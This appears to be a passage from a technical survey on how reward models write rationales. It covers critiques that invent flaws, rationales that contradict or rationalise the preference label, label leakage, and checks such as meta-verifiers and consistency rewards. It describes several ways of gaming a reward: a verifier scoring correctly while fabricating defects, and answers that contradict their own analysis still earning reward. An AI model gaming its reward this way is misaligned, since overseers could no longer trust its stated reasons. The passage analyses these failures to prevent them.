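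When the output is text, the checker also needs whatever the claim compares it with. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that had retrieved three passages about building costs. When a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor, the system replied that the passages did not allow an answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also shown the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range per square foot. A checker would need the passages too, to tell whether this complaint was true.

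Any error a judge reports in an error-free answer is invented, so these answers can be used to count inventions directly. In a test where the judge had the source, Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell by only 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, so a judge can evidently attach a citation to a false complaint. In another test, replacing the right source with a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the count from 12.4 to 20.9.

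Kumar and colleagues also tested a small checker, an entailment model that decides only whether a statement follows from a text. It found 92.7% of the errors in answers based on a source, against 91.5% for a language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it did barely better than chance on summaries, which paraphrase their source. Rationales often paraphrase the outputs ("B sounds friendlier"), so a small entailment model would probably struggle with many of their claims.

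### Object detectors in the training data

Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *VL-GenRM*, brought object detectors into the training of a reward model. VL-GenRM reads an image, a question and an answer, writes a rationale, and then says Yes or No to whether the answer is good. Its designers wanted a source of information outside the vision-language models, whose mistakes otherwise pass from teacher to student. They started with 10,000 examples that had good answers and built the rest in four steps:

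1. A weak vision-language model writes a second answer, which is likely to contain errors.
2. A language model lists the objects that this answer mentions, and two detectors, Grounding DINO and Detectron2, list the objects in the image. If the answer mentions something that the detectors did not find, it becomes a bad example.
3. A stronger model reviews the remaining answers. If one turns out to be roughly right, a language model replaces it with a copy of the good answer in which some objects have changed. In one published example, a description of a zebra has become a description of a deer.
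4. A 72-billion-parameter teacher writes a critique of each answer. It sees the image and the detected objects, and the prompt asks only for "crucial and obvious" errors.

Zhang and colleagues then trained two small models on different versions of the data. The table shows how often each preferred the better answer on VLRewardBench, first on the part about hallucinated answers and then overall.

| Training data | Qwen-VL-7B, hallucination | Qwen-VL-7B, overall | InternVL-4B, hallucination | InternVL-4B, overall |
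|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without detector checks | 70.1 | 61.8 | 77.2 | 67.3 |
| Pairs checked with detectors | 78.2 | 67.3 | 76.6 | 67.9 |
| Pairs with descriptive rationales | 60.4 | 57.0 | 67.4 | 62.4 |
| Pairs with critiques | 78.5 | 70.9 | 80.4 | 71.4 |

Detector checks helped the Qwen model a lot but barely helped the InternVL model. Adding critiques raised both models' overall scores by about 3.5 points, while descriptive rationales did worse than no rationales. The teacher wrote the descriptive rationales after seeing the verdict and had to justify it step by step, whereas the critique prompt withheld the verdict and asked for errors. Since the prompts differ in both respects, it is unclear which difference mattered.

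After this first training, VL-GenRM generated its own rationales for 5,000 more examples per round, and margin-based rejection sampling selected which to keep. This method subtracts the score that follows the bad answer's rationale from the score that follows the good answer's rationale. In the first round, it kept a pair of rationales if the difference was between 0.3 and 1. Two rounds raised the Qwen model's hallucination result from 78.5% to 83.6% and its overall result from 70.9% to 72.6%, but its result on reasoning questions fell from 62.3% to 57.9%.

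As the paper describes it, this selection does not use the detectors. A critique that invented a flaw in the bad answer would lower that answer's score and widen the margin, so rejection sampling has the same weakness as label recovery. None of the percentages measure whether the critiques are true. The hallucination column shows whether VL-GenRM prefers the answer with fewer hallucinations, which it could do even if its own critiques contained them.

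Detectors can also miss objects. VL-GenRM's prompts include a warning that the object list is incomplete, but the second step treats any unlisted object as a hallucination, so a correct answer that mentions a rock the detector missed becomes a bad example. A detector can also confirm that the bakery has a sign, but not whether the sign is legible. Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute VL-GenRM's weaker results on reasoning to its reliance on object detection.

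A detector could still flag some suspicious rationales. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of RationalRewards to name the damaged regions of an image, which Grounding DINO then locates and another model outlines. They use this to illustrate critiques, not to filter them, but if the detector could not find a "cracked window" that a critique mentions, that would be a reason to recheck the critique.

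### CriticGPT and the trade-off with thoroughness

OpenAI's CriticGPT study was an early attempt to measure invented flaws systematically. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each critique contained at least one "fake problem" and at least one nitpick. Because the bug was known, they could judge clearly whether a critique had caught it. They agreed less often on the other questions, including the one about nitpicks, so the measurements of spurious complaints are noisier than those of bugs caught.

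Model-written critiques contained fake problems and nitpicks much more often than human-written ones. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, and people working with CriticGPT produced fewer than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues still called the absolute rate "quite high".

They also found that models which invented more bugs caught more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also false ones. To control this tradeoff, they generated 28 critiques per answer and chose the one with the highest sum of a reward model's score and a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus made the critiques more thorough but led to more spurious claims. They did not know which balance would be best for training a chatbot.

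Another experiment shows why a developer might accept some false alarms. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people checked the report, and in 24% of cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated such answers without a critique, the rating fell substantially in 6% of cases. The other 76% of CriticGPT's reports were not all hallucinated, since a real but minor problem would also leave the rating largely unchanged.

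### A meta-verifier for proof grading

By late 2025, DeepSeek was penalizing invented flaws during training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its defects and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The verifier then served as the reward model for a second model that writes proofs.

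At first, the verifier's reward depended only on its score and on using the right format. The reward for the score was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematicians' score. Shao and colleagues saw that a verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the defects. They therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's written analyses and used the grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported defects exist and justify the score.

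The meta-verifier gives 0 if every reported defect is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all are well founded, it gives 0.5 when the analysis is badly expressed or its score does not match the defects, and 1 otherwise. The verifier's new reward is the old reward multiplied by this grade. The table shows the calculation for a proof that deserves 0.5 because it skips one step, assuming the analysis is correctly formatted and otherwise accurate.

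| What the verifier reports | Its score for the proof | Old reward | Meta-verifier's grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skipped step | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An invented error only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The skipped step and an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No defects | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score can no longer make up for a list of fabricated defects. As the last row shows, the meta-verifier's instructions treat an analysis that reports no defects as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the score term penalizes a missed flaw. The verifier therefore does better to omit a doubtful defect than to report it, which discourages fabrication but may also discourage reports of real defects.

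The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. Since the only grades are 0, 0.5 and 1, the share of analyses with some fault must have fallen from 15–30% to 4–8%. The share with invented defects was no higher, and may have been lower, because some of the faults were bad wording or mismatched scores. However, the meta-verifier that supplied the grades had also supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly. Another round of grading by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

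Shao and colleagues point out that checking a reported defect is easier than finding one, so they replaced human graders with automated checks in their last two rounds of training. The verifier analysed each new proof many times. Each analysis that reported defects then went through several meta-verifications, and it was confirmed if most of them found the defects valid. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough analyses with that score were confirmed. In quality checks, the resulting scores agreed well with experts' judgments.

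A criticism of a proof, such as "Step 3 divides by zero", is often harder to check than a criticism of an image, because the meta-verifier must judge the mathematics as well as the description. It therefore penalises some errors that are not hallucinations under the definition used here, such as misapplying a theorem to a step that the verifier quoted correctly. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends meta-verification to models that check images, with feedback on their explanations as well as their true-or-false decisions.

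## Rationales that ignore or contradict the label

A label-ignoring rationale favours the output that the human rejected, even though the teacher's prompt included the label. It can do this while describing both outputs accurately. In the bicycle example, the prompt states that a person preferred image A, but the teacher writes that B is better because its green is richer. If B's green is richer, checking the description against the images will not reveal the mistake.

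### Three forms of contradiction

A rationale can depart from the label in three ways:

- A full contradiction argues for the rejected output from beginning to end: "B has the richer green and the warmer light, so B is better."
- A split rationale argues for one output and names the other: "B has the richer green and the warmer light. A is better."
- An unresolved rationale gives some aspects to each output and never weighs them: "B has the richer green, but A keeps the sign legible. Both are good edits."

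The split rationale in this list ends with the right verdict, but a student that imitates it learns to argue for the worse image and then name the better one. The reverse can also happen, where the analysis favours A but the verdict is B. An unresolved rationale doesn't contradict the label outright. Its remarks may be specific and true, but it contains no judgement of which matters more.

Liu and colleagues reproduce an output in which DeepSeek-GRM, their reward model for text, gave a verdict that contradicted its own analysis. A user had asked a chatbot for five cheap cryptocurrencies with live prices, then complained that the prices were wrong. In Response 1, the chatbot admitted it had no live data and explained how to look prices up. In Response 2, it apologised and supplied new prices. DeepSeek-GRM compared the responses on six weighted criteria. It rated Response 2 better on price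 accuracy (30%) and updating the table (15%), rated Response 1 better on guidance (20%) and clarity (15%), and treated the two as even on the remaining 20%. By these weights Response 2 led by 45 to 35, yet DeepSeek-GRM gave Response 1 a score of 7 and Response 2 a score of 5. The benchmark's label, which the model had not seen, favoured Response 2.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to measure this gap over many judgments. Two regressions, one with interactions between criteria, predict a judge's overall verdicts from its scores on the separate criteria. The share of the variation in verdicts that the better regression explains is called schematic adherence. Earlier work cited in the paper found values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. A judge can have a low value without contradicting itself. For example, DeepSeek-GRM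 chooses new weights for each request, which would look like inconsistency in a regression with fixed weights.

### Why a teacher resists a label it has seen

Without seeing the label, PARROT's teacher picks the human choice in 64.1% of the text-to-image pairs in MMRB2. If the training pairs are about as hard, it would have picked against the label in roughly 18,000 of the 50,000 text-to-image pairs. The label-recovery check removed about 14,000 text-to-image rationales for faults of all kinds. Even if all of these came from those 18,000 pairs, about 4,000 rationales would remain that argue for a choice the teacher would not have made without seeing the label.

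Wang and colleagues warn that the teacher model may ignore the label it is given as a hint. This is probably most common when the two images differ only slightly. The teacher's preference between such images should be easier to overrule, but it is likely to conflict with the label far more often. Suppose the teacher's own choice differs from the label on 4% of clear pairs, and it keeps that choice in half of those cases. It then ignores 2% of the labels on clear pairs. If its choice differs from the label on 45% of close pairs, and it keeps that choice in only a third of those cases, it ignores 15% of the labels on close pairs.

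A close pair also gives the teacher few differences to cite. If it misses the flaw that decided the human choice, it must either invent a reason for A or report the differences it does find, which may favour B. The order of writing probably matters too, because PARROT's teacher scores every aspect before it writes the summary, and a language model chooses each word partly on the basis of the words before it. Once the teacher has scored B higher on two aspects, a summary in favour of A becomes less likely.

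The problem is older than generative reward models. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) read 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for answers to general-knowledge questions, and judged that 37% did not justify the answer. Another model, given the question "Does Sam Harris worship Shiva?" and the correct answer, no, wrote that Harris is a Hindu and Shiva a Hindu god, and concluded that Harris doesn't worship Shiva. The conclusion matches the answer, but the reasons, the first of which is false, support the opposite one. *SCOTT* attributes this to the model's tendency to choose words that suit the question whether or not it takes the answer into account.

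Liu and colleagues also gave their teacher the answer as a hint, but they still checked each rationale written with this hint and discarded it if its scores contradicted the answer. For one dataset, HelpSteer2, the hint included how strongly people had preferred the better response. This might help with close pairs, because the teacher would then have to justify only a slight advantage. Liu and colleagues don't report the separate effect of including preference strength.

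### Who is wrong when teacher and label disagree

Some of the disagreements between PARROT's teacher and people are the teacher's mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro agrees with people on 74.4% of the same MMRB2 text-to-image pairs, 10.3 points more than the teacher. So on at least 10.3% of the pairs, Gemini agreed with people and the teacher did not. These pairs make up at least 29% of the teacher's disagreements, and the teacher probably missed something in them. The rest could include more of its mistakes, but also bad labels and close calls on which people would differ.

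Liu and colleagues randomly drew ten cases from each benchmark in which DeepSeek-GRM disagreed with the label, and sorted them by hand into four classes, including one for labels that their annotator disputed. They blamed the disagreements mainly on the model, which lacked expert knowledge and struggled with very complex responses and with tasks such as counting and pattern matching. It usually chose suitable criteria but sometimes weighted them badly. The annotator disputed only a few labels, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator may have been wrong.

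Ten errors per benchmark is a very small sample. If the annotator disputed one of the ten labels, the true share among errors on that benchmark could be between less than 1% and about 45%. If the annotator disputed none, the true share could still be 25%. The sample also leaves out every wrong label that DeepSeek-GRM matched. Because DeepSeek-GRM was not given the labels, its errors may differ from the cases where a teacher model is given the label and still writes a rationale against it.

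The cryptocurrency case shows how hard this sorting can be. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure by the model, which could not check whether the prices were current. But if the chatbot that wrote Response 2 had no live data either, it made up the new prices. Many people would then agree with the model's verdict, though not with its praise for the accuracy of those prices. Labels in training data can also be doubtful. Liu and colleagues relabelled part of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, because of quality problems.

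### What is lost by dropping the pair

One objection to dropping these pairs, as PARROT does, is that it selects for easy ones. With the invented rates above, the effect on the overall mix is small. If 300 of 1,000 pairs are close, dropping 15% of these and 2% of the clear ones lowers the share of close pairs from 30% to 27%. The more serious problem is that the dropped close pairs are the ones where the teacher failed to identify or rejected the reason for the human choice, so the student gets the least training where its teacher is weakest.

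Dropping pairs whose rationales ignore the label discards evidence of bad labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the teacher ignores 5% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones. It then ignores 45 right labels and 30 wrong ones, so 40% of the ignored labels are wrong, compared with 10% overall. This makes the ignored labels good candidates for people to recheck. Dropping them all lowers the share of wrong labels to 7.6%, but it also removes the 45 right ones.

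A developer can reply that the teacher's disagreement should carry no weight, because the student is meant to learn what people prefer. Many preferences are matters of taste. A teacher that always favoured bright colours would contradict every label that favoured muted ones, and correcting those labels would replace human taste with the teacher's. This is a good reason not to let the teacher overrule people, but it doesn't justify dropping the pair. If the label takes precedence, developers should keep the pair and give it a better rationale, as Chen and colleagues did. Otherwise, the student learns human preferences only where the teacher can justify them.

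Several teams have found uses for pairs that a model misjudges:

- Liu and colleagues introduced hints because their teacher often failed to judge a pair correctly within a few attempts. Leaving out the hinted rationales lowered the student's average over four benchmarks from 68.8% to 68.0%. They also dropped pairs that the teacher judged correctly on all three unhinted attempts, because these were too easy.
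- Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a reward model for answers to questions about images. They reserved reinforcement learning for pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged at least once, and describe these as pairs with smaller differences between the answers.
- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that discarded preference pairs improved performance after re-annotation. The team did not verify this pool of data for lack of money, and it warns that not all discarded pairs are incorrect or useless.

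None of these results separates the value of a hard pair from the value of a corrected label. To separate them, researchers could take a few hundred pairs whose rationales ignored the label and a similar number of equally close pairs whose rationales passed. Several new annotators would judge each pair without seeing the old label or the rationale. If they mostly confirmed the ignored labels, the teacher was wrong, whereas mostly reversing them would suggest that the labels were. An even split would mean that the pairs are close calls and that a single recorded choice overstates how much people agree. With 200 pairs, the measured share of confirmed labels would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

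A training experiment is still needed to find out which remedy works best. One student model could be trained without the disputed pairs, a second with new rationales for those pairs, and a third with their labels corrected by the new annotators. Each test pair would need several human judgments, because similar labeling errors in the test set could distort the comparison.

### Comparing verdicts and scores with the label

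The simplest test is to extract the verdict and compare it with the label. This catches every full contradiction but misses a split rationale whose last line repeats the label. Two other tests can catch some of these. A program can add up the scores for the separate aspects and compare the totals with the label, as Kan and colleagues do, though this assumes that the scores match the written analysis. Alternatively, another model can read the analysis and judge whether the verdict follows from it.

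| Rationale | Verdict against label | Score totals against label | Analysis against verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full contradiction | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Split, with the right verdict | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Split, with the wrong verdict | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Unresolved, with the right verdict | Missed | Caught if the totals tie or favour the rejected output | Caught if the reader demands a reason for the choice |

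In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a reward model, Critic-RM, on critiques written by its own base model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead of a larger teacher model. The base model reads one response at a time, without the label, and writes ten critiques of it, each with a score from 1 to 10. They keep a pair in the training data only if the response that people preferred has the higher average score.

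Average scores can mask disagreement among critiques. If the preferred response averages 7.1 and the rejected one 6.9, the pair is still kept, even though some critiques may be far too favorable to the rejected response. Critic-RM therefore adds a further step, which has two versions. In one, the base model merges the critiques into summaries, which should keep the common points and drop the unusual ones. In the other, the model grades its own critiques and keeps the best two for each response.

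On RewardBench, a standard reward model trained on the same preference data scored 86.4%, while Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with graded critiques. On the benchmark's hard conversational pairs, the standard model scored 74.5% and the two versions of Critic-RM scored 77.0% and 79.6%. Critic-RM did worse when trained without the filter, especially on those hard pairs.

This is the best evidence for dropping disputed pairs, because the filter helped most where one would expect losing hard examples to hurt. But the unfiltered version kept the contradictory critiques along with the pairs, and Yu and colleagues did not test the same pairs with corrected critiques. Their result therefore shows that a pair with a bad critique can be worse than no example, but it does not show that the pair itself was worthless.

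### Rewarding agreement between analysis and verdict

Reinforcement learning can produce rationales that contradict the label even if the model was first trained to imitate sound ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues often saw their model conclude that response 2 was better and then give "1" as its answer. They attribute this to training that rewards only the final answer. If that answer happens to be right, the response earns full reward despite the contradiction, and the model learns that its analysis and its answer need not agree.

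*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measured a similar trend in models that solve image-based reasoning problems. Under outcome-only training, the rate of inconsistency between reasoning and answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. These models did not judge pairs of outputs, so the rates may not carry over to reward models. The mechanism probably applies to both, since the reward does not depend on the reasoning in either case.

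The remedy in *R1-Reward* is a second model that reads the analysis and the answer and decides whether they agree. The reward becomes

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term is 1 if the model meets the requirement and 0 if not. A correctly formatted response scores 2 if the answer is right and follows from the analysis, 1.5 if the answer is right but contradicts the analysis, and 0.5 if the answer is wrong. Consistency counts only when the answer is right, because a separate bonus for consistency might have taught the model to be consistent at the expense of accuracy.

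This formula can still reward a mismatch. Suppose the analysis favours response 2 but the label is 1. Answering "2" would be consistent and score 0.5, while answering "1" would contradict the analysis and score 1.5. Training encourages answers that score above the average. If a batch contained equal numbers of consistent right answers, inconsistent right answers and wrong answers, the average would be 1.33, so training would still encourage the inconsistent right answers. If three quarters of the answers were right and consistent, and the rest were divided equally between the other two kinds, the average would be 1.75, so training would discourage the inconsistent right answers. The formula therefore works better as the model becomes more accurate.

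The second model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which was also the starting point for training R1-Reward. It checks whether the rationale agrees with the verdict but not whether the rationale is true, so an invented flaw that supports the verdict would receive the full bonus. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that removing the consistency reward led to significant hallucination and made stable evaluation difficult, but they give no score for that version. On VL-RewardBench, R1-Reward scored 64.8% after imitation alone and 71.9% after reinforcement learning. The consistency reward's share of that gain is unknown.

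### Choosing words that depend on the answer

*SCOTT* had tried to prevent the problem at the source in 2023, by changing how the teacher chooses its words. The method is called contrastive decoding. At each step, the teacher calculates how probable each possible next word is given the right answer, and again given a wrong answer or none. It then picks the word with the highest value of

log P(word | right answer) + log [P(word | right answer) / P(word | other answer)]

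The first part keeps the text fluent. The second part favours words that become more probable because of the answer.

For the bicycle pair, the other answer would be the opposite label. Suppose the label is A and the teacher is choosing what to mention next. "Green" has a probability of 0.4 whether the hint is A or B, while "sign" has a probability of 0.2 if the hint is A and 0.05 if it is B. Ordinary decoding picks "green". Contrastive decoding multiplies each word's probability under hint A by the ratio of its probability under A to its probability under B. This gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "green" and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for "sign", so it picks "sign", the word related to the label.

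Three annotators judged 100 rationales for yes-or-no questions. They found that 48% of rationales supported the answer with ordinary decoding, 58% when decoding contrasted the answer with no answer, and 63% when it contrasted the answer with the wrong one. Even with the last method, more than a third of the rationales failed to support an answer the teacher had seen. The annotators' agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact figures are uncertain.

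*SCOTT* also trained its students not to ignore their own rationales. The teacher wrote a rationale for a wrong answer, and the student learned to give that answer when given that rationale. This makes the student's answer depend more on the rationale, which should reduce split rationales. On one dataset, a student trained on human-written rationales mostly answered without using its own rationales, since replacing half their words at random lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points.

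A rationale that depends on the answer does not always support it. The teacher model was asked whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension and was given the answer no. It wrote that the recommended daily intake of sodium is 2,400 mg and that a dozen pickles contain about 0.5 g. That is about a fifth of the recommended intake, so the comparison, if anything, supports answering yes. The annotators still rated this rationale above the one from ordinary decoding.

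## Rationales shaped to fit a known label

A teacher that is given the label may ignore it, or it may do the opposite and rationalise the label after the fact. In the second case, it writes whatever supports the winning output, including reasons that would never have led it to choose that output on its own.

In the bicycle example, a teacher that overlooks the ruined sign must still give a reason to prefer A, and might write, "A's softer green looks more natural on an old bicycle." A's green is softer, and how natural it looks is a matter of taste, so checking each claim separately turns up nothing false. The analysis, verdict and label all agree, and a reader can recover the label from the text. If the hint had named B, the same teacher might have praised B's richer green.

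Giving the teacher the label doesn't always produce a rationale shaped to fit it. The teacher may recheck the images because of the label and find the sign, and anyone can then confirm the damage without knowing which image won. A rationale is at fault when its reasons favour the winner only because the teacher was given the label.

### STaR and the case for giving the answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, made label-conditioned rationales a standard source of training data. Earlier researchers had built models that explained a given answer. STaR used such explanations to teach a model to reason without the answer, in a loop:

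1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for each training question.
2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question it failed, the model tries again with the right answer marked in the prompt. The program keeps this attempt if it ends in that answer.
4. Fine-tuning starts afresh from the original model and uses both sets of rationales. The prompts no longer contain the hint, so the model learns to write the hinted rationales as if it had thought of them unaided.
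5. The improved model repeats the process until its accuracy stops rising.

Hints raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The share of training questions with a usable rationale rose from 69.7% to 86.7%. Hinted rationales made up only 8.5 percentage points of that 86.7%. The rest came from questions the model now answered without a hint, which suggests that it had learned something from the hinted rationales, although it had already trained on some of the same questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, hints supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the questions, and accuracy rose only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

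Reward models need extra data of this kind even more, since a teacher model that isn't shown the label writes a rationale for the wrong output in many pairs. But the filter that Zelikman and colleagues used could miss wrong reasoning that led to a right answer. This was rare when the model added numbers, because wrong working nearly always produced a wrong sum, but in CommonsenseQA a guess was right one time in five. They warned that tasks with a higher rate of lucky guesses, such as binary decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they left filtering these out as an open problem. Choosing the better of two outputs is a binary decision, so the warning applies to reward models. They also tried sampling more varied rationales, instead of giving hints, to get more right answers. More of the right answers then came with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

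A hint can also make the reasoning unnecessary. In runs where some training prompts still contained hints, the model learned that the hinted answer was always correct. For a question about where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but then gave the hinted answer, "train station".

### What the student cannot see

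The student doesn't see the label, but it must learn to write rationales that the teacher could write only by seeing it. Suppose 100 pairs of images differ only in the richness of one colour, and people preferred the richer colour in 55 pairs and the softer one in 45. A label-anchored teacher praises "vivid colour" in the 55 and "natural restraint" in the 45. The student cannot tell from the images which kind of praise comes next, so it learns to write each about as often as the teacher did, followed by the matching verdict.

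If the student samples its rationales, it will agree with people on about 50.5% of such pairs (0.55² + 0.45²). Always choosing the richer colour would reach 55%. The student's text gives no sign of this low agreement, because every rationale in its training data was worded confidently. A better teacher would have written that the images differ only in shade and that the choice is close.

Mahan and colleagues applied STaR's method to reward models. They may have encountered this problem with the student model they trained on rationales generated with the label already known.

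### Reversing the label

A developer could measure how much the label shapes the rationales by giving the teacher a false label. The teacher would write three rationales for each pair: one without a label, one with the true label and one with the label reversed.

If a model argues as fluently for B as for A, its rationale for A shows little more than that a case for A can be made. Pass rates on a label-recovery check would measure this problem. Suppose 95% of rationales written for true labels pass, along with 90% of those written for reversed labels. If a label is as likely to be wrong as right, a passing rationale raises the chance that it is right from 50% to only about 51%. If only 20% of the rationales for reversed labels passed, the chance would rise to about 83%.

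Fluent rationales for both labels would not prove that the original rationale was bad, because both outputs can have real merits. The comparison should therefore also cover false claims and scores. If the teacher can defend A without inventing anything, but can defend B only by denying that the sign is damaged, the reasons for A have support outside the label. If image A gets 3.8 for preserving the scene when the hint is A and 2.6 when the hint is B, 1.2 points of that score depend on the hint.

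No published experiment seems to have tested a reward model's teacher by having it write rationales for wrong labels. The teacher in *SCOTT* wrote rationales for wrong answers, but as training material for its student. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a model explain every possible answer to a question as if it were correct. A second model then read the explanations and chose among the answers. A reward model could similarly compare a case for response A with a case for response B, so that neither response gets credit merely for having a rationale.

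In the closest test on judges, Tapwal and colleagues swapped the tags on two summaries. The tags named the kind of system that wrote each summary, not which summary people preferred. In most runs, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither deserved to win. The five judges had 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

Adding tags changed a judge's explanation even when its verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues put the average change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). By their formula, the explanations with and without tags would point in nearly opposite directions, which is implausible for texts about the same summaries. The figure may instead be another measure they define, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

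The researchers also measured how often an explanation's wording leaned toward the summary that the tags favoured. The share was about 43% for Mistral-7B, 25–35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 10% for the other three judges. These numbers are hard to interpret, since wording that leaned either way at random would score 50%. For the two most susceptible judges, a meaningless badge had about as much effect as a real tag. The experiment is fair evidence that an irrelevant cue can alter a judge's stated reasons without changing its verdict. It doesn't show how well a judge would defend the output that people rejected.

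### Label leakage

A rationale leaks the label if it states or signals the winner without giving evidence, as in "A is clearly the stronger edit." The rationale "B has turned the sign into scribble" also lets a reader infer that A won, but it doesn't leak the label because it gives a reason.

PARROT's scores and winner lines can easily leak the label. An entry for one aspect could read, "Both images handle the scene reasonably well. Score A: 3.8. Score B: 3.2. Winner: A." In the label-recovery check, the model can copy the answer from the last line. Wang and colleagues say this check filters out vague rationales, but it can do so reliably only if the scores and winners are as indecisive as the prose.

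Running the check on separate parts of each rationale would reveal the problem. One run would use only the prose left after a program removed the scores, the winner lines and any sentence naming the better image. Another would use only the scores and winners. If the full text recovered 72% of the labels and the second run recovered 71%, the check would be testing the scores and winners rather than the prose.

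The teacher can also leak the label by mentioning the hint it was given. PARROT's prompt for pairs, as printed, does not forbid a sentence such as "This agrees with the human preference," which would help a rationale pass. A student that imitated the sentence would cite a preference it had not been shown. A word search would find most such sentences.

When the teacher scores a single image, it receives the rationale for the pair as a hint, but the prompt forbids it to mention that hint. The student never sees the hint and should not learn to refer to it. However, the ban also hides any influence the label had on the single-image score through that rationale.

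### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer other than by giving the answer away. Their observer, called a simulator, was T5-Base, a small language model. For each example, it predicted the model's answer from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. They counted an explanation as leaking the answer if the simulator's prediction from the explanation alone was right.

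Write x for the input, e for the explanation and ŷ for the model's answer. The term 1[ŷ | x, e] equals 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from x and e, and 0 if it does not. The benefit of one explanation is

1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

Averaging this over the explanations that do not leak gives LAS₀, and averaging it over those that leak gives LAS₁. The leakage-adjusted simulatability is the plain average of the two:

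LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

In a hypothetical set of 100 rationales, 80 leak the label. The simulator's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% with those 80 and from 60% to 65% with the other 20. The raw gain is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5 = 29 percentage points. The adjusted gain is (35 + 5) / 2 = 20 points, because it weights both groups equally.

The adjustment reduces the reward for leakage but does not remove it. Suppose the 80 leaking rationales were replaced with the bare sentence "A is better" or "B is better", and the other 20 with empty remarks. Accuracy would rise from 60% to 100% in the first group and stay at 60% in the second, so the adjusted gain would be (40 + 0) / 2, again 20 points. LAS₀ does distinguish the two sets, since it is 5 points for the original rationales and 0 for the replacements. But 5 points on 20 rationales is a single correct prediction, so a developer would need a much larger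 sample to rely on that difference.

In this formula, an explanation leaks if the simulator can infer the answer from it, even if the explanation gives excellent evidence. By this measure, human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Hase and colleagues stress that leaking does not make an explanation bad, but some of their examples are plainly weak. To explain why overtired marathon runners might be prone to "exhaustion", a model wrote that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted.

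PARROT's filter keeps almost exactly the rationales that this measure counts as leaking. Few non-leaking rationales remain after filtering, so LAS₀ has almost nothing to average. Anyone applying the measure to PARROT's data would have to do so before filtering.

In one result, models that explained a given answer scored higher on the adjusted measure than models that weren't given one, and the best came close to the score of human explanations. However, explanations score well on this measure when they make a model's answer predictable, whether or not the answer is right.

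### Proxy-GRM: giving the criteria to another model

In *Rationale Matters*, Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) made a similar test part of a reward model's training. Their model, Proxy-GRM, compares two answers to a question about an image. It first writes a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), then assesses both answers against it and gives a verdict. Its input doesn't include the label, but it does include both answers, so the model could pick a winner before writing the rubric and then choose criteria to match.

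To discourage this, a second model, the proxy, receives the image, the question, both answers and the rubric. It doesn't see Proxy-GRM's assessment or verdict, and must find the preferred answer by applying the criteria itself. The reward is

reward = accuracy + proxy + 0.5 × format

The accuracy term is +1 if Proxy-GRM's verdict matches the label and −1 if not. The proxy term is calculated the same way from the proxy's verdict, and the format term is 1 or 0. A correctly formatted attempt earns 2.5 if both models are right, 0.5 if only one is right, and −1.5 if both are wrong. A wrong verdict with a helpful rubric therefore earns as much as a right verdict with an unhelpful one. Qiu and colleagues tried seven schemes that changed the accuracy reward according to the proxy's result, and all seven did worse than this one, even though it looks too lenient.

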